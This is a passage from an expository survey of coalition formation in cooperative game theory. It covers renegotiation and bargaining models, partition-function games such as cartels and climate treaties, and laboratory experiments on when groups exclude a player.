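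For example, if a pair earns 8 and all three players together earn 15, patient players whose agreements are final form the grand coalition immediately, and each gets about 5. With renegotiation, the proposer forms a pair first and ends up with 7⅔, the partner gets 5 and the third player gets 2⅓. Okada concludes that the prospect of renegotiation can cause coalitions to form gradually, even when the core is not empty.

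### A late unit or a lost one

Lee (2013), in *Bargaining and Buyout*, proves a broad version of this result. In Lee's model, one player can pay others upfront for their resources and rights. The sellers then leave, and the buyer bargains in their place. In the main version, the buyer also acquires the sellers' chances to make proposals. If the players are patient enough, every stationary equilibrium has some chance that the grand coalition does not form at once, unless every player is indispensable, meaning that no smaller coalition can earn anything.

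In the other equilibria, which Lee calls inefficient, the loss comes from delay. The players still form an efficient coalition after finitely many rounds, and the loss disappears as δ approaches 1. In Okada's version of the 0–8–9 game, the players lose 1 − δ if the ninth unit arrives one round late, which is 0.05 when δ is 0.95, but they lose the whole unit if the pair leaves for good. Lee's theorem is therefore evidence that players reach the grand coalition late, not that they never reach it.

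Lee's players may also form coalitions that produce nothing and whose only benefit is a stronger position in the next round. When two workers bargain with one firm, one may buy out the other so that the firm faces a single negotiator. If an extra worker adds little to output, this can raise pay above what that worker adds. In a voting game where one player has a veto, the other two may combine so that the veto player cannot win without them.

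The loss can still be permanent if the first agreement cannot be changed. *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (Seidmann and Winter, 1998) separately treats the case of reversible actions, in which players continue to bargain after carrying out an agreement. If players 1 and 2 do a job for 8 that all three could have done for 9, there may be nothing left to renegotiate. Whether Maschler's pair wastes the ninth unit or only postpones it therefore depends on what the players do after signing their contract.

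Expectations can also block renegotiation. In an example of Ray and Vohra's, players 1 and 2 earn 1 together, players 3 and 4 earn 1 together, all four earn 3, and every other coalition earns nothing. The two pairs form and earn 2 in total, one unit less than all four could earn together. Anyone who refuses an offer then expects to make the next one and demand the whole extra unit. Nobody accepts less, so a proposer gains nothing by making an offer the others would accept, and the total can stay at 2 forever.

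This deadlock is easily broken. Existing agreements stay in force after a refusal, so a proposer loses nothing by making a generous offer. Ray and Vohra call players benign if they prefer others to be better off whenever this does not reduce their own payoff. They report a theorem by Hyndman and Ray for games in which coalitions do not affect one another's payoffs. If agreements are binding but renegotiable, the number of possible outcomes is finite, and the players are benign and do not randomize, they eventually reach an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem does not require superadditivity or stationary strategies, and it does not cover how much the players lose before they reach that outcome.

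### Does the grand coalition last, and does it form?

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, separates two questions that the models above answer together: whether players keep a grand coalition once they have it, and whether they always reach one. Heitzig's players can sign agreements, build larger ones on top of them and cancel them again. The results rest on these assumptions:

- Everyone covered by a new agreement must consent to it.
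- In one version of the model, any single member can cancel an agreement. In the other, everyone in the outermost agreement that would end must consent.
- Cancelling an agreement also cancels every larger agreement built on it.
- The members of a new agreement share the surplus it creates, compared with the same situation without it, and each member gets a positive share. Side payments have no limit.
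- The grand coalition always earns the same total, which is higher than under any other arrangement.

With equal shares in the 0–8–9 game, three players who sign together get 3 each. If players 1 and 2 sign first, they get 4 each, and a later agreement with player 3 raises the payoffs to (4⅓, 4⅓, ⅓). The order of signing therefore affects how the players divide the 9.

Heitzig proves that players never dissolve a grand coalition once they have reached it, however patient they are and whichever consent rule applies. If cancelling requires everybody's consent, everybody would have to expect to get more afterwards, which is impossible because the total is already as high as it can be. If one member can cancel alone, a player who wants to end an inner agreement, and the grand coalition with it, could have ended that agreement just before the grand coalition formed, with the same result. The player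 would have done that instead of signing.

This persistence is weaker than being in the core. The core of the 0–8–9 game is empty because any two players could leave together and earn 8. In Heitzig's model, if all three signed together, two of them can't leave as a pair in one step, but must cancel the grand agreement and then sign a new one. If players 1 and 2 signed first and admitted player 3 later, cancelling only the grand agreement leaves their earlier agreement in force, but with equal shares each of them then gets 4 instead of 4⅓. Heitzig also leaves out the case in which one member withdraws while the others stay together.

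The second question has only partial answers. The players always reach the grand coalition if they are impatient enough and every agreement benefits its members. They also reach it if every player prefers every possible grand coalition to every other arrangement and no grand coalition would break up. Three players reach it at any level of patience, although the version in which one member can cancel also requires that certain payoffs are never exactly tied. With three players, a pair can only admit the third or dissolve, and the players who would dissolve it are among those who chose to form it. In the 0–8–9 game, the players therefore eventually gain the ninth unit, though possibly after a delay.

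With four or more players, the grand coalition can fail to form only if players keep forming and dissolving smaller coalitions forever. Heitzig found a four-player example in which two pairs do this in turn, but it relied on an earlier, weaker definition of when a move is worth making. Under the current definition, no equilibrium can follow a cycle on a fixed schedule, because each player's prospects must fall somewhere in the cycle, and a player whose prospects are about to fall would rather not move. Nobody has shown whether players could cycle at random, so it remains open whether they always reach the grand coalition.

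The sharing assumption prevents any player from demanding the whole surplus, which rules out the kind of refusal that kept Ray and Vohra's two pairs apart. Heitzig finds that the outcome also depends on how the surplus is defined. If members share the gain in their long-run payoffs, and every agreement makes its members better off in those terms, n players reach the grand coalition in at most n − 1 steps. If they share only the gain in current payoffs, the grand coalition is hardest to reach when players are patient, because they lose little by waiting for a better division.

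### Threats that limit a division

A negotiator with a threat can demand its full value first and then bargain over the rest, or bargain over everything and use the threat only if the proposed deal is worse. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, find that the first approach applies to what individuals can get without an agreement and the second to what coalitions can get by leaving.

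One extension of the Nash bargaining solution takes coalitions into account. Its symmetric version still maximizes the product of the players' gains, but only over divisions that no coalition would leave. It follows from Nash's axioms, adapted to coalitions, and one new axiom about what happens when payoffs are scaled up.

If A, B and C can earn 150 together in the earlier game, the solution is 50 each. A and B could earn 90 as a pair, but this doesn't change the solution because they already receive 100 together. If A could also get 15 alone when there is no agreement, the solution would change to (60, 45, 45), even though A would never choose to take the 15. The pair's threat matters only when the total is smaller. If all three earn 130 together and single players again get nothing, an equal split would give A and B less than 90 together, so the solution is (45, 45, 40).

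This version has no solution when the core is empty. Vohra and Ray then require that any coalition threatening to leave divide its own worth by the same rule. They prove that, with this restriction and a mild condition on the players' bargaining weights, a solution that distributes the full total exists whenever the grand coalition earns at least as much as any partition.

In the 0–8–9 game, a pair that leaves must split 4 and 4, so it can credibly threaten to leave only if both members currently get less than 4. The solution is (4, 4, 1), and any of the three players can be the one who gets 1. Player 3 cannot break up this division by offering player 2 5 units, because the new pair would have to share equally. Players who can sign any contract would not be bound by such a rule, and the same objection applies to Hart and Kurz's tests, which exclude the same offer. If players do accept equal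 sharing within pairs, player 3 gets the whole ninth unit, instead of the ⅓ that renegotiation gives.

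## When a coalition's payoff depends on how outsiders group

The bargaining models above give each coalition a fixed worth, whatever the other players do. But companies that merge change the price their rivals can charge, and countries that cut pollution also clean the air of countries that don't. Economists call such effects externalities. Because of them, a player may do better by staying out and benefiting from the others' cooperation than by joining.

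### A worth for every partition

In 1963 Robert Thrall and William Lucas replaced the worth v(S) of a coalition S with a worth v(S; P) that also depends on P, the partition of all players into coalitions. These worths together form a partition function. For three players it contains ten numbers instead of seven, because a player alone can earn one amount when the other two form a pair and another when they stay separate.

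This change breaks the merging step in the usual argument for the grand coalition. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, gives an example in which three separate players earn 3 each. If two of them merge, the pair earns 7 and the third player gets 0. All three together earn 8. Every merger benefits the coalitions that merge, so the game is superadditive in the natural extended sense. Yet the first merger lowers the total from 9 to 7, because the pair gains 1 while the outsider loses 3, and the second merger raises it only to 8.

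### Three firms and a cartel

In a Cournot oligopoly with three identical firms, each firm decides how much of the same product to make. Firms that form a coalition, or cartel, act as one seller. We can scale the units so that the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, and the first unit would sell for 1 more than it costs to make. With m separate sellers, each then produces 1/(m + 1), the price exceeds the cost by 1/(m + 1), and each seller earns 1/(m + 1)². A cartel of two firms earns no more than a single firm competing against it.

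| Partition | Each coalition earns | Each firm earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| A pair and a single firm | 1/9 | 1/18 in the pair, 1/9 alone | 2/9 |
| All separate | 1/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 |

Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, trace what happens if one firm leaves the full cartel. Its profit rises from 1/12 to 1/9 if the other two stay together. But those two would then earn only 1/18 each, and either could earn 1/16 by leaving the other, so they split up. The first firm to leave then also earns 1/16, which is less than the 1/12 it gave up, so a firm that foresees the split stays in the cartel.

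In Hart and Kurz's terms, the full cartel fails the δ test, which assumes the deserted firms stay together, and passes the γ test, which assumes they scatter. The γ test gives the right answer here because the deserted firms want to scatter. Under a more pessimistic assumption, like the one behind the α test, the deserter would expect the other two firms to do their worst. They could flood the market and drive the deserter's profit to zero, so it should accept almost any share of the cartel's profit. Ray and Vohra call this conclusion absurd because flooding the market would ruin the other two firms as well.

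The cartel has the highest total only because customers are not players in this game. On the same scale, customers gain 1/8 under the cartel and 9/32 when the three firms compete. Including these gains raises the total to 3/8 under the cartel and 15/32 under competition.

### Whether the deserted players stay together

A second example from Ray and Vohra has the opposite outcome. Three players who produce a public good together get 1 each. If one leaves, the other two still produce some of it and get ¼ each, while the deserter benefits for free and gets 2. If everyone is alone, nobody produces anything and all get 0. The remaining two prefer ¼ to 0, so they stay together and the deserter can count on 2. However the grand coalition divides its total of 3, at least one member gets 1 or less and therefore has a reason to leave, although the total then falls to 2½.

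The same tension arises when groups fight over a prize. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) models players who form groups and spend resources to win, where a grand coalition amounts to peace. If players who desert alone expect their old group to stay intact, only a contest of everyone against everyone is stable. If they expect it to collapse, peace can last, provided that members of a winning group do not lose too much by sharing the prize.

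Suppose three players can share a prize of 1 peacefully and get ⅓ each. In this model, if one player deserts and the other two stay together to fight for the prize, the deserter gets 4/9 after costs, because each member of the pair is fighting for only half the prize and so spends little. If the pair splits up, the deserter gets 1/9. The other two get 1/9 each either way, so the deserter cannot predict from their payoffs whether they will stay together.

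The recursive core derives the outsiders' reaction rather than fixing it in advance. A group that considers leaving assumes that the remaining players will reach a division in the core of their own smaller game, and the theory works up from the smallest groups to the whole set of players. In games that are not superadditive, it can predict a partition with less than the highest total payoff.

Suppose three parties, Left, Middle and Right, face a financial crisis, and each gets 0 under a caretaker government. If Left and Middle govern, they lose 2 between them because they are blamed for spending cuts, while Right gains 10. Middle and Right would earn 4 between them by governing together, and Left and Right would lose 1. In both cases the party left out gets 0. A government of all three would earn only 1 in total. The parties' combined payoff is highest, at 8, when Left and Middle govern,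 but those two would rather have a caretaker government. Middle and Right therefore form the government, for a total of 4. Right would be willing to pay the other two to govern without it, but players can pay only members of their own coalition.

If the deserted players face something like the 0–8–9 game, their core is empty, and the recursive core gives no prediction of how they will respond to the desertion. Later versions assume either the best or the worst for the deserter in that case.

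The argument so far does not explain why the deserted pair in the public-good example does not lure the deserter back, since all three could share another ½. Ray and Vohra accept that the outcome should be efficient if players can renegotiate any agreement. But the deserter's bargaining power comes from having left, and after it returns, another player might threaten to leave. This is less of an obstacle if players can build new agreements on top of old ones, as in Heitzig's dynamic model, because the deserter does not have to give up its earlier position first.

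### Maskin's game in every order of arrival

Maskin uses a similar game to argue that the grand coalition should not form. Players 1 and 2 can produce 12 together, players 1 and 3 can produce 13, and players 2 and 3 can produce 14. When a pair forms, the player left out free-rides on its production and gets 9. All three together produce 24, and if no one joins with anyone else, each player gets nothing. The grand coalition therefore has the highest total, since the three possible pairs give totals of 21, 22 and 23 when the outsider's 9 is included.

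The players arrive one at a time, and those already present can make offers to the newcomer. With the order 1, 2, 3, the reasoning runs backwards from what happens if player 2 turns player 1 down:

1. Players 1 and 2 then compete for player 3. Whoever loses free-rides and gets 9, so player 1 bids at most 13 − 9 = 4 and player 2 at most 14 − 9 = 5.
2. Player 2 wins by paying 4 and keeps 10. Player 1 gets 9.
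3. Player 1 must therefore offer player 2 at least 10 to join.
4. Once players 1 and 2 are together, player 3 can free-ride on them and will not join for less than 9.
5. The grand coalition would leave player 1 with 24 − 10 − 9 = 5. Signing up only player 2 would leave 12 − 10 = 2. Player 1 does better by making no serious offer and getting 9.

Players 2 and 3 form a pair, and the total is 23. Maskin states that the other five orders lead to a similar result but does not work through them. Applying the same bidding rule to each gives the following payoffs.

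| Order of arrival | Pair that forms | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3 | 2 and 3 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 23 |
| 1, 3, 2 or 3, 1, 2 | 2 and 3 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 23 |
| 2, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 22 |

Maskin is right that the grand coalition never forms. The order of arrival determines which player free-rides and whether the players waste 1 or 2 units of payoff. The last player to arrive always does worst, because the first two are still separate and there is no coalition to free-ride on yet.

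The size of the free ride matters much more. If it is worth f instead of 9, player 1 in the order 1, 2, 3 can get 23 − 2f from the grand coalition and f by staying out, so the grand coalition forms as long as f is at most 7⅔. The limit is 7⅓ or 7⅔ in every other order. A free ride worth slightly less than 8, an equal share of 24, is therefore enough to keep the grand coalition from forming.

The result also depends on players joining one at a time. Player 3 accepts 4 when the other two are separate but demands 9 once they have formed a pair. Players 1 and 2 could remove that demand by building the γ reaction into their agreement, with a contract that is void unless player 3 also signs. Player 3 would then have no pair to free-ride on, and the three could divide the extra unit equally, giving payoffs of 9⅓, 10⅓ and 4⅓.

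In *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, De Clippel and Serrano (2008) reach the same inefficiency without Maskin's auction. Each coalition divides its worth by a version of the Shapley value, which gives the three players 7½, 8 and 8½ in the grand coalition. Each would rather free-ride for 9. If players name coalitions in turn, and a coalition forms only when all its members have named it, the first player names a coalition of one. The other two then form a pair, since they would get nothing apart.

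Maskin stated in 2003 that his procedure always leads to the grand coalition when externalities are absent or negative, but he proved this only for three players. De Clippel and Serrano give a four-player counterexample with no externalities, in which two pairs form and earn 110 in total, although all four players together could earn 120. Free riding explains the inefficiency in Maskin's own example, but his procedure can also be inefficient without it.

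### How many firms stay out of a cartel

With more than three firms, a deserter must work out whether the remaining cartel is large enough to survive. In Bloch's *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, firms propose cartels in sequence. Members share profits equally, and a cartel cannot lose or admit members once it has formed. A firm can also commit to staying out.

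Suppose L firms have stayed out and m remain. If the m firms form a cartel, there are L + 1 sellers and each member gets 1/[m(L + 2)²]. If they all separate, each gets 1/(L + m + 1)². The cartel is at least as good for them when m is at least (L + 1)². With three firms in total and one outside, only two remain, fewer than the four required, so they split. With six firms in total and one outside, five remain and they stay together. The outsider then earns 1/9, more than the 1/24 it would get in a full cartel.

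Firms therefore keep opting out until one more departure would make the rest collapse. The number of outsiders is the smallest L for which

n − L < (L + 2)² + 1.

| Firms | Cartel | Outsiders | Cartel member's profit | Outsider's profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1/16 | – | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1/36 | 1/9 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1/81 | 1/9 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 1/425 | 1/25 | 0.16 |
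| 100 | 92 | 8 | 1/9,200 | 1/100 | 0.09 |

A full cartel would earn a total profit of 0.25 whatever the size of the industry. In an industry of 100 firms, only eight stay out of the cartel, but total profit is almost two thirds lower. It is still about nine times what the firms would earn with no cartel. The cartel's large size is consistent with an earlier finding by Salant and co-authors, cited by Bloch, that a cartel in this kind of market raises its members' profits only if it includes at least four fifths of the firms.

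Ray and Vohra drop the assumption of equal shares and let firms bargain over the division as well. Patient firms still end up with nearly equal shares, and every equilibrium leads to the cartel in the table. Bloch's rule allows two cartel sizes when firms are exactly indifferent. With five firms, for example, the four that remain earn 1/36 each whether or not they join together. In Ray and Vohra's model, the four-firm cartel forms.

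Their method extends the average-worth rule to all symmetric games with externalities. For each set of coalitions that could already have left, it finds the size of the next coalition that gives its members the highest average worth, given how the remaining players will then group. It starts with the last player and works back to the first.

This prediction requires somebody to make an acceptable offer at every stage. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples with five players, if four form a group, they earn 6 together and the fifth earns 2. If three form a group, they earn 3 together and the other two earn 8 together. The method predicts a group of four, for a total of 8. But in another equilibrium, two players keep making offers that they know the others will refuse. The other three eventually form a group and get about 1 each, and the two who waited share 8. The total of 11 is the highest of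 any partition in this game, so the only loss from stalling here is the delay.

Under their rule, the player who refuses an offer proposes next. Montero instead chooses each proposer at random. The players then agree immediately if every merger benefits those who merge, but the partition they form may still be inefficient. Neither rule is always more efficient than the other.

In *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra 1997), players start in the grand coalition rather than making offers in sequence. Groups may break away, and the pieces can break up further but never merge again. A departure counts only if the partition it leads to would survive. With five to eight Cournot firms, the outcome must be inefficient, as in the table. But with nine, an efficient agreement exists, whereas Bloch's model leaves one firm outside a cartel of eight. The grand coalition survives when the smaller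 cartels on which a deserter would free-ride are unstable, and whether it survives can change back and forth as the number of firms rises.

*Equilibrium Coalition Structures in Three-Player Symmetric Games*, published in the journal *Games* in June 2025, works out when these two theories agree. In an example from the paper, all three players together earn 8.1, a pair earns 6 and leaves the outsider with 0.1, and separate players earn 2 each. In sequential bargaining, a pair forms because its members average 3 instead of 2.7, so the three players earn 2 less in total than if they had all joined together.

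The grand coalition can survive in the other theory if it pays 4, 4 and 0.1. A player who gets 4 could leave with the one who gets 0.1, but that partner must receive at least 2 or would leave the pair too. This leaves at most 4 of the 6, so the move gains nothing. An equal split of 2.7 each would not survive. The theories disagree only when sequential bargaining leads to a pair first and

worth of all three + 2 × worth of a separate player ≥ worth of the outsider + 2 × worth of a pair.

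In the example, both sides equal 12.1. If the three players together earned 8 instead of 8.1, giving two members 4 each would leave the third with less than the outsider's 0.1, and both theories would predict a pair. Both theories also predict a pair in the 0–8–9 game, where the left side is 9 and the right side is 16. When mergers benefit outsiders, the theories always agree for three players. With four or more, either theory can be the one that predicts larger coalitions.

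### Agreements between countries

International environmental treaties raise the same problem, since every country benefits from lower emissions whether or not it signs. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution prevented is worth 1 to every country, and preventing q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone prevents 1 unit. The k members of an agreement take one another's benefits into account, so each prevents k units.

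| Signatories | Units prevented | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 455 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 500 |

If one country leaves an agreement of k countries and the others stay together, the country that leaves gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2. The gain is 31.5 when k is ten and zero when k is three. The largest stable agreement therefore has three members, whether there are ten countries or two hundred.

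Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993 and Scott Barrett in 1994 reached similarly pessimistic conclusions in more general models. Carraro and Siniscalco found that stable agreements are usually small, and that payments to newcomers can enlarge them if some countries commit to staying. Barrett found that many countries may sign when cooperation adds little to what they would do anyway, but few sign when it would add a lot.

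These results depend on the δ reaction. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed in 1997 that the deserted countries would scatter, which makes full cooperation stable. In the example, a country that left the agreement of ten would then get 9.5 instead of the 50 it gets by staying. Montero notes that this assumption ignores whether scattering is in the deserted countries' own interest. Those nine countries would get 41.5 each by staying together and 9.5 by scattering, so their threat to scatter is hard to believe.

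Ray and Vohra's method gives an answer between the two when countries can commit to their groups one after another. With ten countries, two form an agreement first, and the other eight then form another. Each of the two gets 66 and each of the eight gets 36, for a total of 420. None of the eight leaves, because the remaining seven would split into a pair and a group of five, and the deserter would get only 33.5. Free riding still wastes 80 of the possible 500, but much less than in an agreement of three. The extremely pessimistic prediction of a three-country agreement comes from assuming that a deserter expects nobody else to follow.

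### Three research teams and one prize

Sometimes everyone is better off if a player stays out. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (Manheim, 2023), posted on a forum for charity donors, argues that people who share a goal should not judge a project only by what it adds to the work others would do anyway. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine, each may decide that it adds little to the others' work and stop, and then nobody develops the vaccine. Manheim recommends crediting each team with its Shapley value.

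Toby Crisford replied with a numerical example in which success is worth 8, however many teams succeed, and each team costs 2. With k teams, the expected net value is 8 × (1 − ½ᵏ) − 2k.

| Teams at work | Chance of success | Expected prize | Cost | Net value | Added by the last team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 | −1 |

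The net value is highest, at 2, with one or two teams. Each team's Shapley value is ⅓, the average of 2, 0 and −1. (Crisford first thought it would be above 2, and Vasco Grilo corrected this.) If three teams each go ahead whenever their Shapley value is positive, all three will take part and reduce the net value to 1. The Shapley value is positive because it averages over orders in which a team arrives first, and it does not change when the other two teams are already at work.

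Grilo answered that a positive value shows only that taking part beats doing nothing, and that a team should also compare taking part with other uses of its money. This helps if the team has something better to do, but not if the alternative is to do nothing, which is what one of the three teams should do here. Manheim later conceded that Shapley values are the wrong tool for choosing projects.

In the table, a team on its own is worth 2 and all three together are worth 1, but a team is worth 2 only if the other two do no work. The three teams therefore can't earn 6 by splitting up. There is one prize, and if all three teams work, their total is 1 whether they form one coalition, two or three. The total rises only if somebody stops working. A partition function would show that regrouping the working teams leaves the total unchanged, while a fixed worth for each coalition does not.

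Crisford's solution was for the teams to talk and choose how many should go ahead. A grand coalition that can tell one member to rest earns 2, and no partition earns more. If it also shares the gain, each team, including the one that rests, gets ⅔ instead of the ⅓ it would get if all three worked.

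## Evidence from laboratory bargaining and coalition governments

The bargaining models give different predictions for the 0–8–9 game because they assume different rules about who may propose and whether agreements are final. A laboratory experiment can set these rules explicitly. The experimenter assigns each coalition a worth in points, pays the participants for the points they earn, and records which coalitions they form.

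### One proposal, then nothing

In *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, Okada and Riedl (2005) studied groups of three in which one person proposed a coalition and a division. The others then accepted or rejected it, and a rejection left everyone with nothing. Anyone left out of a pair also got nothing. In the 1999 version of the paper, a pair earned between 70% and 93.3% of what all three could earn together.

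Under this rule, a large majority of proposers chose a pair. If people cared only about money, the grand coalition would form every time, because a responder who gets nothing after a rejection should accept almost any offer, so the proposer should invite both others and keep nearly all of the larger total. Between a sixth and almost a third of the participants were excluded. Since a pair excludes one person in three, pairs formed in between about half and nearly all of the groups. The proposers' choices wasted between 5% and 20% of the possible total.

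In Okada and Riedl's explanation, people reject offers they consider unfair, even when this costs them money, and proposers expect them to. Suppose nobody in the 0–8–9 game accepts less than 2½. The proposer then keeps 5½ in a pair but only 4 in the grand coalition, because the third player adds 1 to the total and must be paid 2½. Resentment of low offers therefore makes the pair more profitable for the proposer here, as patience does in the bargaining models.

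### A laboratory version of the 0–8–9 game

Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021), in *Equal division among the few*, let the bargaining continue after a rejection. Three people could share 300 points, and a pair could share 260. This is the 0–8–9 game with pairs worth 7.8 instead of 8. The computer drew the first proposer at random, and after a rejection one of the other two proposed. The 108 participants played 20 rounds each, with new groups every round. Half of them played a second version that added 100 points to each person's payoff in every coalition structure, so a person left out of a pair got 100.

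| | Outsider gets 0 | Outsider gets 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All three share | 300 | 600 |
| A pair shares | 260 | 460 |
| Outcomes that were pairs | 78% | 95% |
| Pairs in the first five rounds | 60% | 82% |
| Pairs in the last five rounds | 94% | 100% |
| Opening offers to one partner that failed | 22% | 17% |
| Opening offers to both others that failed | 38% | 65% |

The results fit Maschler's prediction very well. Pairs formed in 623 of 720 cases and the grand coalition in 96, and exclusion became more common as people gained experience. His guess about the division was also close. Under this proposal rule, patient and self-interested players who choose their partners at random would give the proposer 156 of the 260 and the partner 104. But by the last round, more than 80% of pairs in the first version and all pairs in the second split equally. Equal splits in pairs were rare in the first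 round of the first version, so people seem to have learned them during the experiment.

In both versions, each member of a pair gets 30 points more than from an equal three-way split, and the total falls by 40. Funaki and colleagues think people felt less guilty about leaving somebody with 100 points than with none. That is plausible, but the second version also made the pair richer, and the design cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

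### Does exclusion grow as the surplus shrinks?

An experiment with a single set of worths cannot show whether people respond to the size of the third player's contribution. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, used ten sets with 360 students in Tokyo. In every set, the three players, A, B and C, could earn 120 together and nothing alone, and only the worths of the pairs varied. Any player could make an offer at any time within five minutes, and the whole group saw it. The player receiving an offer had to wait 15 seconds before accepting, which gave the third player time to make a better one. Acceptance was final.

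Grouping the ten games by what C adds to A and B gives a clear answer.

| C adds to A and B | A and B earn as a pair | Games | Gain to A and B each from excluding C, with equal shares | Groups forming the grand coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 4 | 20 | 12% |
| 20 | 100 | 3 | 10 | 24% |
| 30 | 90 | 2 | 5 | 48% |
| 50 | 70 | 1 | −5 | 91% |

The average-worth rule predicts exclusion in every row but the last. It correctly predicts the direction of change, but behaviour changes gradually, and almost half the groups included C when this cost A and B 5 points (15 yen, or about ten US cents) each. People may be less generous when more money is at stake.

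Shinoda and Funaki attribute the pattern to the core. The grand coalition formed more often in the five games with a non-empty core, and more often still when the core was large. But those are mostly the games in which C adds more. The three games in which C adds 20 allow a better comparison. The core is empty in one, contains a single division in another and contains many in the third, and the grand coalition formed in 26, 31 and 31 of 120 groups respectively. Making the core non-empty while leaving C's contribution to A and B unchanged had little effect. In the two games where C adds 30, the one with the larger core produced fewer grand coalitions, 51 against 63. Neither comparison is perfect, since the weaker pairs' worths also changed.

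Groups sometimes excluded B instead of C, the player who added least. Although A and B always earned more than A and C, groups formed the pair of A and C 265 times, compared with 520 for A and B. C could join A by outbidding B, and in 242 of the 265 cases A received more than half of what A and B could have earned together. Such bidding can increase the waste. In the game where the pairs are worth 100, 90 and 70, groups lost at least a sixth of the possible total on average.

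When all three agreed, they most often divided the 120 equally. Of the 367 grand coalitions, 148 did so, 115 gave A and B the same amount and C less, and only 73 gave the three shares in the order implied by their worths.

The rule also works with four players. In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) ran four games with 520 students. In two of them the grand coalition earned 200, or 50 each if shared equally. In the first of these, no trio earned more than 120, or 40 each, so nobody could gain from exclusion under equal shares. In the second, players 2, 3 and 4 could earn 160 without player 1, or 53⅓ each. When people bargained freely, that trio formed in 7 of 172 groups in the first game and 41 of 172 in the second. A gain of 3⅓ points each was enough to reduce how often the grand coalition formed, from 77% of groups to 59%.

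### The rules of proposing

Chessa and colleagues also compared free bargaining with two stricter procedures, both of which should in theory produce the grand coalition in these games. In Eyal Winter's procedure, players take turns stating what they want for joining any coalition. Once a coalition's value covers its members' demands, the player who made the latest demand chooses which such coalition forms. In the procedure of Hart and Mas-Colell, one player makes an offer to everyone still present. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with only what they can earn alone.

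| Procedure | Groups per game | Player 1 adds 40 to a trio worth 160: all four | Trio without player 1 | Player 1 adds nothing: all four | Trio without player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free bargaining | 172 | 59% | 24% | 12% | 63% |
| Demands in turn | 48 | 13% | 56% | 0% | 56% |
| One offer to everyone | 40 | 48% | 13% | 45% | 18% |

The two strict procedures differ far more from each other than theory predicts. Under Winter's, whoever completes a coalition can drop a player who has asked for more than that player adds. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's, even a null player, who adds nothing to any coalition, can block the deal, which protects the weakest player. Chessa and colleagues think that proposers included the null player because they feared a rejection. An earlier paper, *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), found that Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure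 brought more cooperation, but Winter's better matched payoffs to the players' real power when the grand coalition formed.

The effect is even larger in the ten games that Shinoda and Funaki took from *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (Nagel, Nash and colleagues, 2012). In the 2012 experiment, the three players voted for one another until one became the agent for all and divided the money. Nobody could refuse the division. According to Shinoda and Funaki, nearly all groups in that experiment formed the grand coalition, and more than half of those shared equally. Under free bargaining, only 31% of groups formed the grand coalition.

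The agents had good reason to be fair. The same three people kept the same roles throughout, so an agent who took everything could expect retaliation in the next round. Shinoda and Funaki tested repetition by keeping some of their own groups together. Repetition made no clear difference without a chat window, and they conclude that the voting procedure was mainly responsible. But the test is weak, because their groups met only ten times and both the roles and the worths changed each time.

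The order of decisions can matter even when there is nothing to divide. In *Invitation Games*, Abe, Funaki and Shinoda (2021) gave each of three players a list of coalitions they would like to belong to. A player earned 30 points for joining a coalition on their list, 0 for joining one that was not, and 15 for staying out. Ninety students played ten such games, each once with everyone deciding at the same time and once with players deciding in turn. Groups earned more in every game when they decided in turn. In the game where everyone wanted only the coalition of all three, the difference was 23% of the highest possible total. Players who had to decide without seeing the others' choices could stay out only because they feared that somebody else would.

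Players who decided in turn needed foresight, which they often lacked. In one game the first player should have joined, because the second would then have stayed out to avoid being joined by the third. Only 8 of 30 first players joined. The models of sequential bargaining assume much longer chains of reasoning than this.

### Talk and fairness

A chat window raised the chance of the grand coalition in Shinoda and Funaki's experiment, especially when the same people stayed together and could make plans for later rounds. In Chessa and colleagues' game where player 1 adds 40, chat raised the number of groups forming the grand coalition from 23 of 44 to 31 of 42 when people exchanged full offers, but had no significant effect when they exchanged demands. In both experiments everyone in the group could read every message, so neither tests Maschler's lunch, at which two players talk without the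 third. Private messages might well have made exclusion easier. Shinoda and Funaki do show that exclusion does not require secrecy, since C could see and answer every offer.

Ideas of fairness also affect who is excluded. Suppose three players have 4, 3 and 2 votes, and a coalition needs 5 to win a prize. Any two players can win, so this is the three-player majority game, and no player is stronger than another. But if partners share in proportion to their votes, the player with 2 gets 40% of the prize from joining the player with 3 and only 33% from joining the player with 4. The two smaller players therefore prefer each other. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) confirmed, in a laboratory and on two online platforms, that the player with the most resources is often left out. Players with more resources claimed larger shares, and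 those with fewer expected this and approached one another from the outset.

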